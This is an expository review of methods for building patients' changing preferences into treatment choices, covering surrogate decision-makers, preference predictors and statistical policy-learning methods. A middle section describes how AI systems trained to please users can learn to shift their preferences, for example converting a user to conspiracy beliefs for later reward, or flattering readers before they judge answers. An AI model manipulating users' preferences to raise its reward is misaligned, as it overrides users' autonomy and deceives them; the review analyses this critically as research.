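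The case for using the public's values is strongest in budget decisions, where everyone pays and nobody knows who will fall ill. Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, discusses how adaptation complicates these decisions. If a health service used only the values of patients who had adapted, curing them would look less worthwhile because they had coped well. However, Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that when healthy people value a state such as blindness, their answers measure fear. A doctor can also learn very little from a public average about what an individual patient wants.

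Choosing a treatment is harder when the treatment changes the patient's preferences. Suppose 70% of patients survive after surgery with a colostomy and 60% after radiotherapy without one, and nothing else differs. If *u* is the utility of life with a colostomy, the expected utility is 0.70 × *u* for surgery and 0.60 for radiotherapy, so surgery is better when *u* is above 0.86. The standard gamble values listed in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* range from 0.80 to 0.91, on both sides of that threshold.

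Now take a patient who puts *u* at 0.80 today and would put it at 0.91 after a year with a colostomy:

| | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the patient's values today | 0.56 | 0.60 | Radiotherapy |
| By their values after surgery | 0.64 | 0.60 | Surgery |
| By their values after radiotherapy | 0.56 | 0.60 | Radiotherapy |

The patient will think afterwards that their treatment was the right one, whichever they had, so we can't use their satisfaction to judge the doctor's advice. There is also no single later utility to use, because the patient's later utility depends on the treatment. If a surgeon later reverses the colostomy, the value the patient gives to living with one may fall again.

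The reason for the change matters. If *u* rises because the patient discovers that the bag is less trouble than they feared, the doctor should explain this beforehand, and 0.91 is the better estimate. If the patient has only started using the scale differently, the higher number is no reason to operate. The hard case is a patient who accepts that they would adapt and still doesn't want the colostomy. The doctor can tell them how people like them usually feel a year later, but replacing their answer with 0.91 would overrule them.

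Relying on later utility is more dangerous when the treatment affects the patient's judgement. Suppose an antidepressant triggers hypomania in a patient with bipolar disorder. The patient, now full of energy, values that state at 0.95, but valued it at 0.50 when well. Under a rule that maximises later utility, the side effect would count as a success. Treatment policies that let the preference weight change from stage to stage need a safeguard against this. For an individual's treatment, the most defensible starting point is the patient's current utility after they have heard what patients at later stages report.

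### Patients who cannot speak

When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors usually ask a relative or another surrogate to decide as the patient would have decided. This works only if the patient's earlier preferences still apply. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about their preferences more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without a serious illness.

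To test surrogates, researchers ask patients what they would want in imagined situations and ask the surrogates to guess the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 such studies. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates did no better when the patient had picked them or discussed treatment with them.

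More recent work has found similar results. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median agreement across studies was 71%, and half of the results were between 64% and 75%. A few small studies in that review found that discussion helped, but *I Wish I Knew* (2025) concludes that planning conversations don't easily improve accuracy.

Surrogates can guess a patient's answer wrongly even when they understand the patient's wishes. If 30% of patients' yes-or-no answers change on a second asking, purely through random slips, each answer has about an 18% chance of differing from the patient's settled view. Even a surrogate who knew that view perfectly would then match only about 82% of the answers. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that surrogates who understand the patient's wishes may also have a different attitude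 to risk.

Percentages like these can also flatter surrogates when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. The surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but their agreement with patients was close to what chance would produce. The study's counts allow a comparison with a rule that ignores the individual and always guesses the answer most patients gave:

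| Choice | Surrogate right | Majority guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Trial that adapts as results come in, or the drug | 49% | 58% |

Guessing the majority's preference did better every time, by almost five points on average. It had an unfair advantage because the majority was determined from the same patients it was tested on, so a fair test would use new patients. It would also be wrong for every patient in the minority, who most need someone who knows them.

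A patient preference predictor is a statistical model that uses the answers of people with similar characteristics, such as age or religion, to estimate what a patient would choose. It is meant to be more accurate than guessing that the patient wants what most people want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using one. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests instead. Many of the surrogates thought they should control how the prediction affected the decision. Some feared that hospitals would use the predictor to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities.

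In 2024, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own material, such as emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions. This answers part of the complaint that a predictor treats the patient as a typical member of a group. But few people write about ventilators, and what they post is often meant for an audience. The model could also generate fluent reasons that the patient never held, which a grieving family might find hard to question. A convincing test would withhold treatment choices that patients had already made, have the model predict them, and compare its accuracy with that of surrogates and the majority guess.

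Even an accurate predictor faces an objection based on autonomy. Respecting a patient's autonomy means acting on a decision the patient made for their own reasons, and a prediction is not a decision. The objection also applies to a relative's guess, although the patient may have wanted that relative to decide regardless of how accurate the guess would be. The objection is much weaker if the patient agreed in advance to using a predictor. Without such agreement, the prediction is best treated as evidence for the surrogate to consider.

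### Systems that influence the preferences they serve

Treatment may, as a side effect, change what a patient wants. An AI system trained to satisfy people may learn to cause such changes, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a cognitive state θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action depends on θ, and the action can change θ.

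In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first showing, which earns a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later showing earns +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him, even though he would have objected at the start. The hypomania example has the same structure.

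Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that |
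| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still influence people |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing is often the only option |

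Current and later utility in medicine correspond roughly to initial and final reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots resembles using final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them.

Relying on initial preferences doesn't prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some incentives for influence, since the system no longer gains by converting Bob. But it still gains immediately from clickbait, and only a system with a longer horizon would account for the loss of trust that follows.

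ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having no system. It then discards any policy if another acceptable one is at least as good by every version's values and better by at least one's. In the colostomy example, both treatments are acceptable if untreated cancer is usually fatal. Neither is better than the other by both sets of values, so the rule excludes withholding treatment but leaves the choice between surgery and radiotherapy open.

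These are theoretical examples, but AI systems can shift at least some preferences in practice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

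In a second experiment, run with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything, but hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. What people talked about seems to matter more than the passage of time.

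Some of this shift probably comes from new information. After five minutes with the AI, people rated it as more supportive than they had expected, and someone who learns that a service is better than they thought has good reason to use it more. Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would choose, not whom they later confided in. The results show that a system can influence preferences, but not that its training gave it an incentive to do so.

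Other preferences appear more stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people said that the instructions they had written for an ideal AI about 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. They saw their old answers before judging them, which makes agreement easier. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, so a person's principles for AI could stay the same while their habits of confiding change.

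Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI systems affect preferences over time, and to require, among other things, that people endorse the changes on reflection. That test can't decide between the treatments in the colostomy example, because the patient would endorse either one afterwards. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, because a person can have views about the change itself. A patient might welcome getting used to a colostomy but refuse a drug that would make them indifferent to their family. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such views directly, and suggest letting people evaluate the move from one set of preferences to another.

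## Learning a treatment policy from questionnaires about preferences

A clinician who recommends treatments by the formula u = w × benefit + (1 − w) × tolerability needs the patient's preference weight *w*, but few patients could say whether theirs is 0.55 or 0.65. Luckett and colleagues think it is hard to get a composite outcome directly from patients without a high-quality questionnaire. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, think patients would need special training to choose the weight themselves.

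Statisticians have borrowed a solution from educational testing. Teachers infer how good students are at algebra from their answers to problems, rather than asking them directly. In the same way, a researcher can ask patients simple questions about treatment and infer the weight from their answers.

### Inferring the weight from yes-or-no answers

Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, did this for a single choice between two treatments. They assume that each patient has a hidden score *s*, which can be any number, and that the patient's weight is w = Φ(s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, a score of 1 gives 0.84, and a score of −1 gives 0.16.

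Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many exams, connects the score to the answers:

probability of answering yes to question j = 1 / (1 + e^−(aⱼ + bⱼs))

The number aⱼ reflects how readily people generally say yes to the question, and bⱼ reflects how strongly their answer depends on their preference. Zhong and Wang used made-up questions of this kind in a simulation. For one question, with b = 2.96, a patient with a score of −1 says yes 16% of the time and a patient with a score of 1 says yes 99% of the time. For another, with b = 0.16, the figures are 56% and 64%, so the answer provides almost no evidence of what the patient wants.

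Researchers estimate aⱼ and bⱼ from the pattern of answers across all patients, since questions that depend on the same score tend to get matching answers. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible weight for a particular patient.

An invented example shows how this affects treatment. Suppose half the patients have a weight of 0.8 and half have a weight of 0.3. The questionnaire asks whether they would put up with drowsiness to have fewer symptoms, and 80% of the first group and 40% of the second say yes. Before the question, a patient's expected weight is 0.55, which is below the 0.6 threshold from the earlier A/B example, so the recommendation is B. A patient who says yes has a two-thirds chance of being in the first group, so the expected weight rises to 0.63 and the recommendation changes to A. If the patient then says no to a second question with the same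 percentages, the expected weight falls to 0.50 and the recommendation returns to B.

The expected weight is enough here because A's lead over B, 0.5w − 0.3, is linear in *w*. Butler and colleagues use ordinary regression to predict each outcome under each treatment from the patient's characteristics and answers. They then combine the predictions using the expected weight and pick the treatment with the higher total.

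Kosorok and colleagues also describe a quicker calculation that finds the single score that best fits a patient's answers. It fails when a patient gives the pro-benefit answer to every question, because a higher score always fits better. The weight then goes to 1, which means no side effect could outweigh any benefit. Ten answers aren't enough to justify that conclusion, and averaging over all the plausible weights avoids it.

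Butler and colleagues prove that, with a fixed questionnaire, the estimated rule becomes as good as the best possible rule based on that questionnaire as the number of patients grows. They also prove that the number of questions has to grow too for the estimated rule to match one based on every patient's actual preference. Extra patients help researchers learn what each question measures, but they don't provide more answers from each patient.

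### When a weighted sum is enough

Real preferences may not take the form of a weighted average, but Butler and colleagues prove that this often doesn't matter when there are two treatments. Their result covers any utility function for which the treatment with the higher expected utility is also better, on average, on at least one of the two outcomes. For each patient, some weighted average then selects the same treatment as the utility function. If that treatment is better on benefit, a weight on benefit close to 1 selects it, and if it is better on tolerability, a weight close to 0 does.

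The condition can fail. A patient who fears a rare but disastrous outcome might prefer a treatment whose results vary less, even if it is worse on both averages.

The weight that reproduces one choice may also be wrong for the next. Suppose a patient wants the most beneficial treatment with a tolerability of at least 0.5. The patient would choose B (benefit 0.6, tolerability 0.7) over A (benefit 0.8, tolerability 0.4), which implies a weight of at most 0.6. But the patient would also choose C (benefit 0.8, tolerability 0.55) over D (benefit 0.6, tolerability 0.9), which implies a weight of at least 0.64. This is consistent with the theorem because the weight can vary with the patient's characteristics, and so with the scores the treatments would have for that patient. But if a questionnaire yields only one weight per patient, that weight will predict one of the two choices incorrectly.

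With three treatments the result no longer holds. Suppose the options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on benefit and tolerability. A patient who wants some of each may reasonably choose the third, but that option never has the highest weighted sum, because one of the other two always scores at least 0.5. The later methods, which allow more treatments, still use weighted sums.

### What the answers leave open

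Butler and colleagues illustrated the method with data from CATIE, a trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Its first phase randomised patients to one of five drugs. Butler and colleagues grouped the four newer "atypical" drugs together and compared them with the older drug, perphenazine. They measured benefit with a standard symptom scale and harm by counting side effects and adverse events. The preference data were patients' answers to nine of the ten yes-or-no questions in the Drug Attitude Inventory. The newer drugs tended to do better on symptoms and perphenazine on side effects, so the recommendation often depended on the weight given to each.

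It is less clear that the inventory measured the weight. Someone may have a poor attitude to medication because earlier drugs didn't work, which reflects a belief about whether drugs work rather than how much side effects matter to them. The model finds the hidden score that best explains the answers, whether or not that score is the weight.

Even if the score represents the right trade-off, the answers only put patients in order. When scores follow a standard normal distribution, Φ spreads the weights evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose everyone's weight is really between 0.7 and 0.9, so that the correct formula is w = 0.7 + 0.2 × Φ(s). Every answer has the same probability as before, so no amount of questionnaire data could reveal the mistake. In reward learning terms, the answers don't identify the weight. But the mistake affects treatment, because a patient with the median score now has a weight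 of 0.8 instead of 0.5 and should get A instead of B.

To do better, researchers need data that connect preferences to outcomes, such as patients' satisfaction with their results. In the dissertation *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes*, Butler (2016) had already used patients' contentment with earlier stages to extend the method to several decisions, and had also proposed replacing fixed formulas with flexible curves.

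### Latent Utility Q-Learning

Latent Utility Q-Learning, or LUQ-Learning, appeared in 2023 and its developers have since revised it. It handles any number of outcomes and decisions. Let *e* be the patient's list of preference weights and *y* the list of outcomes at the end of treatment. The utility is again a weighted sum:

u = e · y = e₁y₁ + e₂y₂ + e₃y₃

Take two invented treatments for back pain, with each outcome scored from 0 to 10 and higher scores better:

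| | Pain | Enjoyment of life | Activity | u with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | u with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment P | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Treatment Q | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

Nobody observes *e*, so nobody observes *u* either, and ordinary Q-learning has no outcome to work with. LUQ-Learning gets round this by splitting the expected utility into two parts. For a patient with history *H* who receives treatment *a*,

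mean(u | H, a) = mean(e | H) · mean(y | H, a)

The first part is the patient's average preference, given their answers so far. The second is the predicted outcomes, which a researcher can estimate without knowing anyone's preferences. With two decisions, the method works like this:

1. Fit a model of how preferences produce answers, using all the patients' questionnaires.
2. For each patient, calculate the average preference given everything known before the second decision. In their simulations, the developers drew 2,000 possible sets of weights and averaged them, counting a set more heavily the better it explained the patient's answers.
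3. Fit a regression that predicts each outcome from the history and the second treatment.
4. Multiply the predicted outcomes by the average weights and add them up. The total is Q₂, and the second rule picks the treatment with the highest Q₂.
5. Find the first rule as in ordinary Q-learning, with the best Q₂ as the outcome.

The developers also define modal and robust versions of the policy, for patients whose preferences remain uncertain after the questions.

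### Preferences that affect the outcome

Splitting the utility this way is valid only under an assumption called sequential preference independence. At each decision, patients with the same recorded history but different preferences must be equally likely to get each treatment and have the same prospects under it. Randomisation ensures the first condition but not the second.

Adherence is an obvious way for the second part to fail. Suppose a tablet relieves symptoms but causes drowsiness. Patients who care most about symptoms take every dose, while those who care most about drowsiness skip doses. The two groups are the same size, and their recorded histories are identical:

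| | Weight on benefit | Benefit | Tolerability | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take every dose | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Skip doses | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

The tablet is worth 0.72 to these patients because each group uses it in the way that suits it. But the formula multiplies the averages and gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60. If an injection that nobody can skip scores 0.65 on both outcomes, LUQ-Learning will recommend the injection, and both groups will be worse off.

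A better questionnaire reduces this error because the answers are part of the history and would help tell the two groups apart. Butler and colleagues make a similar assumption for their single decision. Kosorok and colleagues point out that a researcher can relax the part about outcomes by modelling the product of weight and outcome directly, but this requires another model that may be wrong.

### The questions in the BEST trial

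The BEST back-pain trial collects three kinds of preference data, and LUQ-Learning uses a separate response model for each. The models start from two hidden scores per patient, v₁ and v₂, which are converted into three weights by dividing e^v₁, e^v₂ and 1 by their sum. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

Before each of the two treatment decisions, patients answer 12 questions, each a choice between two scenarios. The model is the same as the one for yes-or-no answers, except that each answer can depend on both hidden scores.

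At the same two points, patients rank the three outcomes by importance. The model gives a ranking a lower probability for each of the three pairs of outcomes that it orders differently from the patient's true weights. In the simulations, patients have about a 32% chance of reporting their true order before the first decision and a 76% chance before the second. The developers chose the settings that produce these figures rather than estimating them from patient data. Patients in the trial can rank outcomes as equal, but the model doesn't allow ties.

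After each stage, patients rate their satisfaction with the most recent treatment from 1 to 7. In the model, high ratings are more likely when the patient's own weighted outcome is high. With the first-stage settings, a patient gives the top rating 12% of the time if the weighted outcome is 5 out of 10, and 38% if it is 8.

The satisfaction ratings connect patients' preferences to outcomes, which the yes-or-no answers don't. Suppose two patients both finish with little pain but can't do much. If one is satisfied and the other isn't, the satisfied one probably cares more about pain. However, the model relates satisfaction only to final outcomes. Someone whose pain has fallen from 9 to 5 may be much more satisfied than someone whose pain has risen from 2 to 5, but if they have the same weights and the same scores on the other outcomes, the model predicts the same rating for both. It could therefore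 attribute a difference in satisfaction to patients' values when it comes from their expectations.

### Results with simulated patients

The developers tested LUQ-Learning on simulated patients in a copy of the BEST design, with 400 runs for each sample size. They compared it with a policy that maximises the plain average of the three outcomes, one that maximises the final satisfaction rating, and one that knows everyone's true preferences. The table shows the average gain in utility over the treatments that the simulated trial had assigned, in points on the 10-point scale:

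| Policy | 300 patients | 600 patients | 2,400 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences known | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.303 |
| LUQ-Learning | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.213 | 0.288 |
| Plain average of outcomes | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.203 | 0.277 |
| Final satisfaction only | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.203 | 0.341 |

With 600 patients, about the number planned for the real trial, LUQ-Learning beats the plain average by 0.006 points out of 10, a difference no patient would notice. Even perfect knowledge of preferences adds only 0.019 points.

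The figures also don't match the developers' description of the simulation. In that description, the second treatment has no effect on one outcome and exactly opposite effects on the other two, so the expected plain average is 5 whatever the patient gets. A policy that maximises this average should do no better than random assignment, yet in the table it gains almost as much as LUQ-Learning. Either the simulation differed from its description or the calculation of the gains is biased upward. The last column is odd too, because a policy that uses only satisfaction ratings does better than one that knows the true preferences. The table is therefore weak evidence for any ranking of the methods.

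In a second set of simulations, the developers lengthened treatment from two stages to as many as eight. With 600 patients, the gap between LUQ-Learning and learning with known preferences shrank from 0.087 to 0.049, presumably because each stage added more answers. The developers describe these preferences as evolving, but in the published equations each patient's preference stays fixed while the relationship between the questions and that preference drifts.

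They also tried a wrong assumption about how preferences vary across patients. As the sample grew from 300 to 4,800 patients, the error in the estimated preferences fell by 72% with the right assumption but only 7% with the wrong one, so adding patients did little to make up for the wrong assumption.

The most informative test copies the CATIE trial, with one decision and two outcomes that conflict strongly. It also allows a comparison with Butler and colleagues' method. The gains are in the simulation's own units, so only the comparisons between policies mean anything:

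| Policy | 200 patients | 1,500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences known | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| LUQ-Learning | 3.27 | 3.64 |
| Plain average of outcomes | 3.02 | 3.07 |
| Yes-or-no answers only (the 2018 method) | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| Final satisfaction only | 2.19 | 2.63 |

With 100 patients, LUQ-Learning does no better than the plain average. It achieves 30% of the possible improvement over that average with 200 patients, and 45% with 1,500.

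The 2018 method does worse than ignoring preferences, and its average error in the weight barely falls, from 0.21 with 100 patients to 0.20 with 1,500. This is probably because it sometimes gets the direction of the scale wrong. In this simulation, a yes is as likely to indicate concern about side effects as concern about symptoms. Reversing the sign of every bⱼ and every patient's score leaves the probability of the answers unchanged, so the answers don't determine which end of the scale is which. A method that guessed the direction would get everyone's weights backwards in about half the runs, and a rough calculation puts the resulting average error at about 0.2.

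LUQ-Learning avoids this problem because satisfaction ratings reveal the direction. But a researcher who has read the questions also knows the direction and can set it, so the 2018 method would probably do much better in practice than this table suggests.

### Preferences that change between stages

LUQ-Learning gives each patient one set of weights for the whole course of treatment. Zhong and Wang's method, Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL), estimates a new weight at every stage. It allows more than two treatments and questions with more than two possible answers, but only two outcomes, efficacy and toxicity. Zhong and Wang assume that the latest questionnaire matters more than earlier ones, so they base each stage's weight on that questionnaire alone.

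APP-RL works backwards from the last stage, like Q-learning, but its rules are decision trees. A tree might assign drug 1 to patients under 60 with mild symptoms and drug 2 to everyone else. A doctor can read such a rule and object to it, which is hard to do with the hundreds of trees of the random forests in LUQ-Learning's simulations. Zhong and Wang compare possible splits using an estimate that is reliable in large samples if either their model of how patients got their treatments or their model of the outcomes is correct.

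In the version they tested, however, the trees split on patient characteristics, not on questionnaire answers. Preferences affect how the method scores past outcomes when building the tree. So for a single decision, two new patients with the same characteristics get the same recommendation even if they want opposite things. In later stages, preferences can have some influence because the tree can split on the patient's utility so far. Zhong and Wang note that splits could use all the observed data, and including the answers would be an obvious improvement.

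The tests of APP-RL also used only simulated patients. With one decision, two treatments and 300 patients, APP-RL found the best treatment for 87.1% of patients, compared with 70.6% for Butler and colleagues' method. With 1,000 patients, the figures were 96.6% and 77.3%. But the true best rule was itself a small decision tree, and Butler and colleagues' method used linear regressions, which can't reproduce a tree exactly. Both methods inferred preferences from the same kind of yes-or-no model, so the gap probably has little to do with how they inferred preferences.

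The best treatment in this test also depended only on two patient characteristics. Zhong and Wang adjusted the simulated outcomes to each patient's preference so that preferences never changed which treatment was best. The test shows that APP-RL can recover a tree from preference-weighted outcomes, but it can't show that the method gives different treatments to people with different preferences. The adjustment also makes outcomes depend on hidden preferences, which conflicts with APP-RL's independence assumption.

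With two stages and three treatments at each, APP-RL got both treatments right for 90% to 94% of patients when the true rule was a tree, and for 82% to 85% when it wasn't. Random guessing would get both right about 11% of the time. These runs used 1,000 or 2,000 patients, more than the 600 planned for BEST.

Letting preferences change raises the question of whose values count. APP-RL adds up the utility of each stage, using the patient's weight at that stage. Suppose two first-stage drugs lead to identical results at the second stage, 0.9 for efficacy and 0.2 on a toxicity scale where higher is better. One drug leaves the patient's weight on efficacy at 0.4, which makes the second stage worth 0.48. The other raises the weight to 0.8, which makes it worth 0.76. If the first-stage results are equal too, APP-RL favors the second drug only because it changes what the patient wants. Carroll and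 colleagues warn about this way of scoring outcomes, known as real-time reward.

### Testing the methods on real patients

None of the three papers reports using its method to guide a real patient's treatment. Only Butler and colleagues' analysis of CATIE uses real patients' data, and that trial had already assigned the treatments. The BEST results for LUQ-Learning come from simulated patients who, except in the test with the wrong assumption about preferences, answer questions exactly according to the response models. Real patients may instead choose a scenario because of its wording, or rate a treatment highly because they like the physiotherapist.

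Data from BEST could test part of this without changing anyone's treatment. Researchers could estimate each patient's weights from the earlier answers alone, then check whether the weighted outcome predicts the final satisfaction rating better than the plain average does. If it doesn't, there is little reason to use the weights to choose treatments. If it does, the weights capture something about what pleases patients, though this could include their expectations as well as their values.

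## Inferring utilities from clinicians' treatment choices

Few clinics give patients a questionnaire about their preferences, but nearly all record which treatments their doctors chose. If doctors try to give each patient what suits that patient best, those records contain evidence about what patients want. Luckett and colleagues use this idea to estimate the preference weight without asking patients.

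### Estimating the weight and the success rate together

The method covers one decision between two treatments, with two outcomes combined in the usual way: u = w × first outcome + (1 − w) × second outcome. Clinicians are assumed to choose the treatment with the higher expected *u* with probability ρ, and the other treatment the rest of the time. Nobody observes *w* or ρ, so the method estimates both from the same records:

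1. Fit regressions that predict each outcome from the patient's characteristics and the treatment.
2. Take a grid of weights between 0 and 1. For each weight, work out which treatment has the higher predicted *u* for each patient, and check whether the patient received it.
3. For each weight, find the success rate that makes the observed matches and mismatches most likely.
4. Keep the weight with the highest likelihood.

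If *m* of the *n* patients received the treatment that a given weight favours, the likelihood of that weight and success rate is

L(w, ρ) = ρ^m × (1 − ρ)^(n − m)

Clinicians may find some patients harder to treat than others. A fuller version therefore lets the success rate depend on the patient's characteristics *x*, through the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(x·β)). Step 3 then becomes a logistic regression, and the likelihood is

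L(w, β) = product over all patients of e^(mᵢ × xᵢ·β) / (1 + e^(xᵢ·β))

where mᵢ is 1 if patient *i* received the treatment that the weight favours and 0 otherwise.

The weight can also depend on the patient's characteristics. That creates too many combinations for a grid, so Luckett and colleagues use a random search that concentrates on values that fit well. Two patients with the same recorded characteristics still get the same weight. The method might show that older patients mind side effects more, but it can't show how preferences differ between two 70-year-olds whose other recorded characteristics match.

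In simulations, the method worked well when clinicians were usually right. With 100 patients, a true weight of 0.25 and clinicians who chose correctly 80% of the time, the estimates averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The resulting rule gave the wrong treatment to 3% of patients. When clinicians were right only 60% of the time, the estimates averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the rule was wrong for 12% of patients.

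### Antidepressants in STEP-BD

Luckett and colleagues applied the method to the part of STEP-BD in which patients and doctors chose treatments together. The decision was whether to take any of ten antidepressants. One analysis weighed depression against mania, and another weighed depression against the average severity of side effects such as tremor and sedation.

The results differ between the preprint and the article published in 2021. The preprint's mania analysis used only age and history of substance abuse as patient characteristics, and the published analysis added others, including race, insurance and initial symptoms. Each table cell gives the preprint's figure and then the published one. Figures for quantities that vary between patients are averages.

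| Outcome weighed against depression | What varies between patients | Weight on depression | Clinicians' success rate | Gain over usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Nothing | 0.115, 0.039 | 0.403, 0.431 | 0.1%, 1.8% |
| Mania | Success rate | 0.115, 0.039 | 0.405, 0.440 | 3.1%, 3.9% |
| Mania | Success rate and weight | 0.173, 0.334 | 0.405, 0.448 | 7.1%, 8.3% |
| Side effects | Nothing | 0.798, 0.601 | 0.460, 0.462 | 5.6%, 5.2% |
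| Side effects | Success rate | 0.034, 0.100 | 0.482, 0.472 | 6.9%, 5.7% |
| Side effects | Success rate and weight | 0.239, 0.378 | 0.460, 0.487 | 9.3%, 6.1% |

The weights are very sensitive to the assumption about clinicians' mistakes. In the published side-effect analysis, the simplest version implies that a point of depression matters 1.5 times as much as a point of side effects. When the success rate is allowed to vary, the same patients and treatments imply that a point of depression matters only one ninth as much.

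The gains are hard to compare because each version measures its gain with its own estimated weights. The preprint's 0.1% also doesn't match its own table, where the weight and average scores imply about 1.5%. The average scores, which don't depend on the weights, are more encouraging. In the published mania analysis, the depression score falls from 2.48 under usual care to between 2.32 and 2.34, and the mania score falls from 0.87 to between 0.80 and 0.86. But we don't need to know the weight to prefer a policy that really improves both outcomes. Treatment was also not randomised, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain part of the gain.

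A statistical test strongly rejected the idea that all patients share one weight (p < 0.001). But the data provide little evidence about which patients care more about which outcome. In the preprint's mania analysis, a history of substance abuse greatly raised the weight on depression, with a coefficient of 7.6, but in the published analysis the coefficient is −1.7, with a standard error of 2.7.

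### A success rate below one half

All twelve estimates of the success rate are below 0.5, which implies that clinicians chose the better treatment less often than they would have by chance. Yet the method assumes that clinicians approximately do what is best for each patient. Luckett and colleagues comment only that the estimates are similar across versions.

The likelihood shows how this can happen. When the success rate is the same for everyone, the best-fitting ρ for a given weight is simply the agreement rate, m/n. Putting that back into the formula gives

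log L = n × [ρ ln ρ + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)]

This is lowest at ρ = 0.5 and rises towards both ends, with the same value at 0.4 as at 0.6. The grid search therefore picks the weight whose agreement rate is furthest from one half, in either direction.

Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and clinicians' choices match a weight of 0.7 for 56% of them and a weight of 0.1 for 40%. If these are the only candidates, the method selects 0.1, because its likelihood is about 400,000 times higher. Clinicians contradicted this weight more often than 0.7, and selecting it implies that they were wrong about 60% of their patients. Someone who believed the original premise would choose 0.7.

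The preprint's main text has no safeguard against this. The published article adds a theorem stating when the data determine the weight and the success rate uniquely. It also shows that a simpler condition is enough, namely that clinicians do better than a coin toss for every patient. Luckett and colleagues explain that such conditions exclude a malevolent clinician who systematically chooses poor treatments. But the published algorithms don't enforce the coin-toss condition, and the STEP-BD estimates violate it.

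That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem's more technical conditions could still hold. Those conditions rely on the assumed formula for clinicians' mistakes. Suppose clinicians actually follow a weight of 0.4 and are right 60% of the time. A weight of 0.7 recommends the same treatment for most patients and the opposite treatment for the rest. This weight would explain the records equally well if clinicians were right 60% of the time with the first group and 40% with the second. The theorem excludes this explanation because the formula doesn't let the success rate jump between patients for whom the two weights agree and those for whom they disagree. But real clinicians may well do worse with one kind of patient, and the treatment records alone can't rule that out.

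The published appendix also simulates clinicians who are right only 20% to 40% of the time. The method recovers the true weight about as well with them as with clinicians who are right 60% to 80% of the time, so a success rate below one half doesn't ruin the estimate if the model is correct. However, precision gets worse as the rate approaches one half from either side, and the simulations don't cover rates between 40% and 60%. The estimated rates for STEP-BD all lie in that range, which may be one reason the weights move so much.

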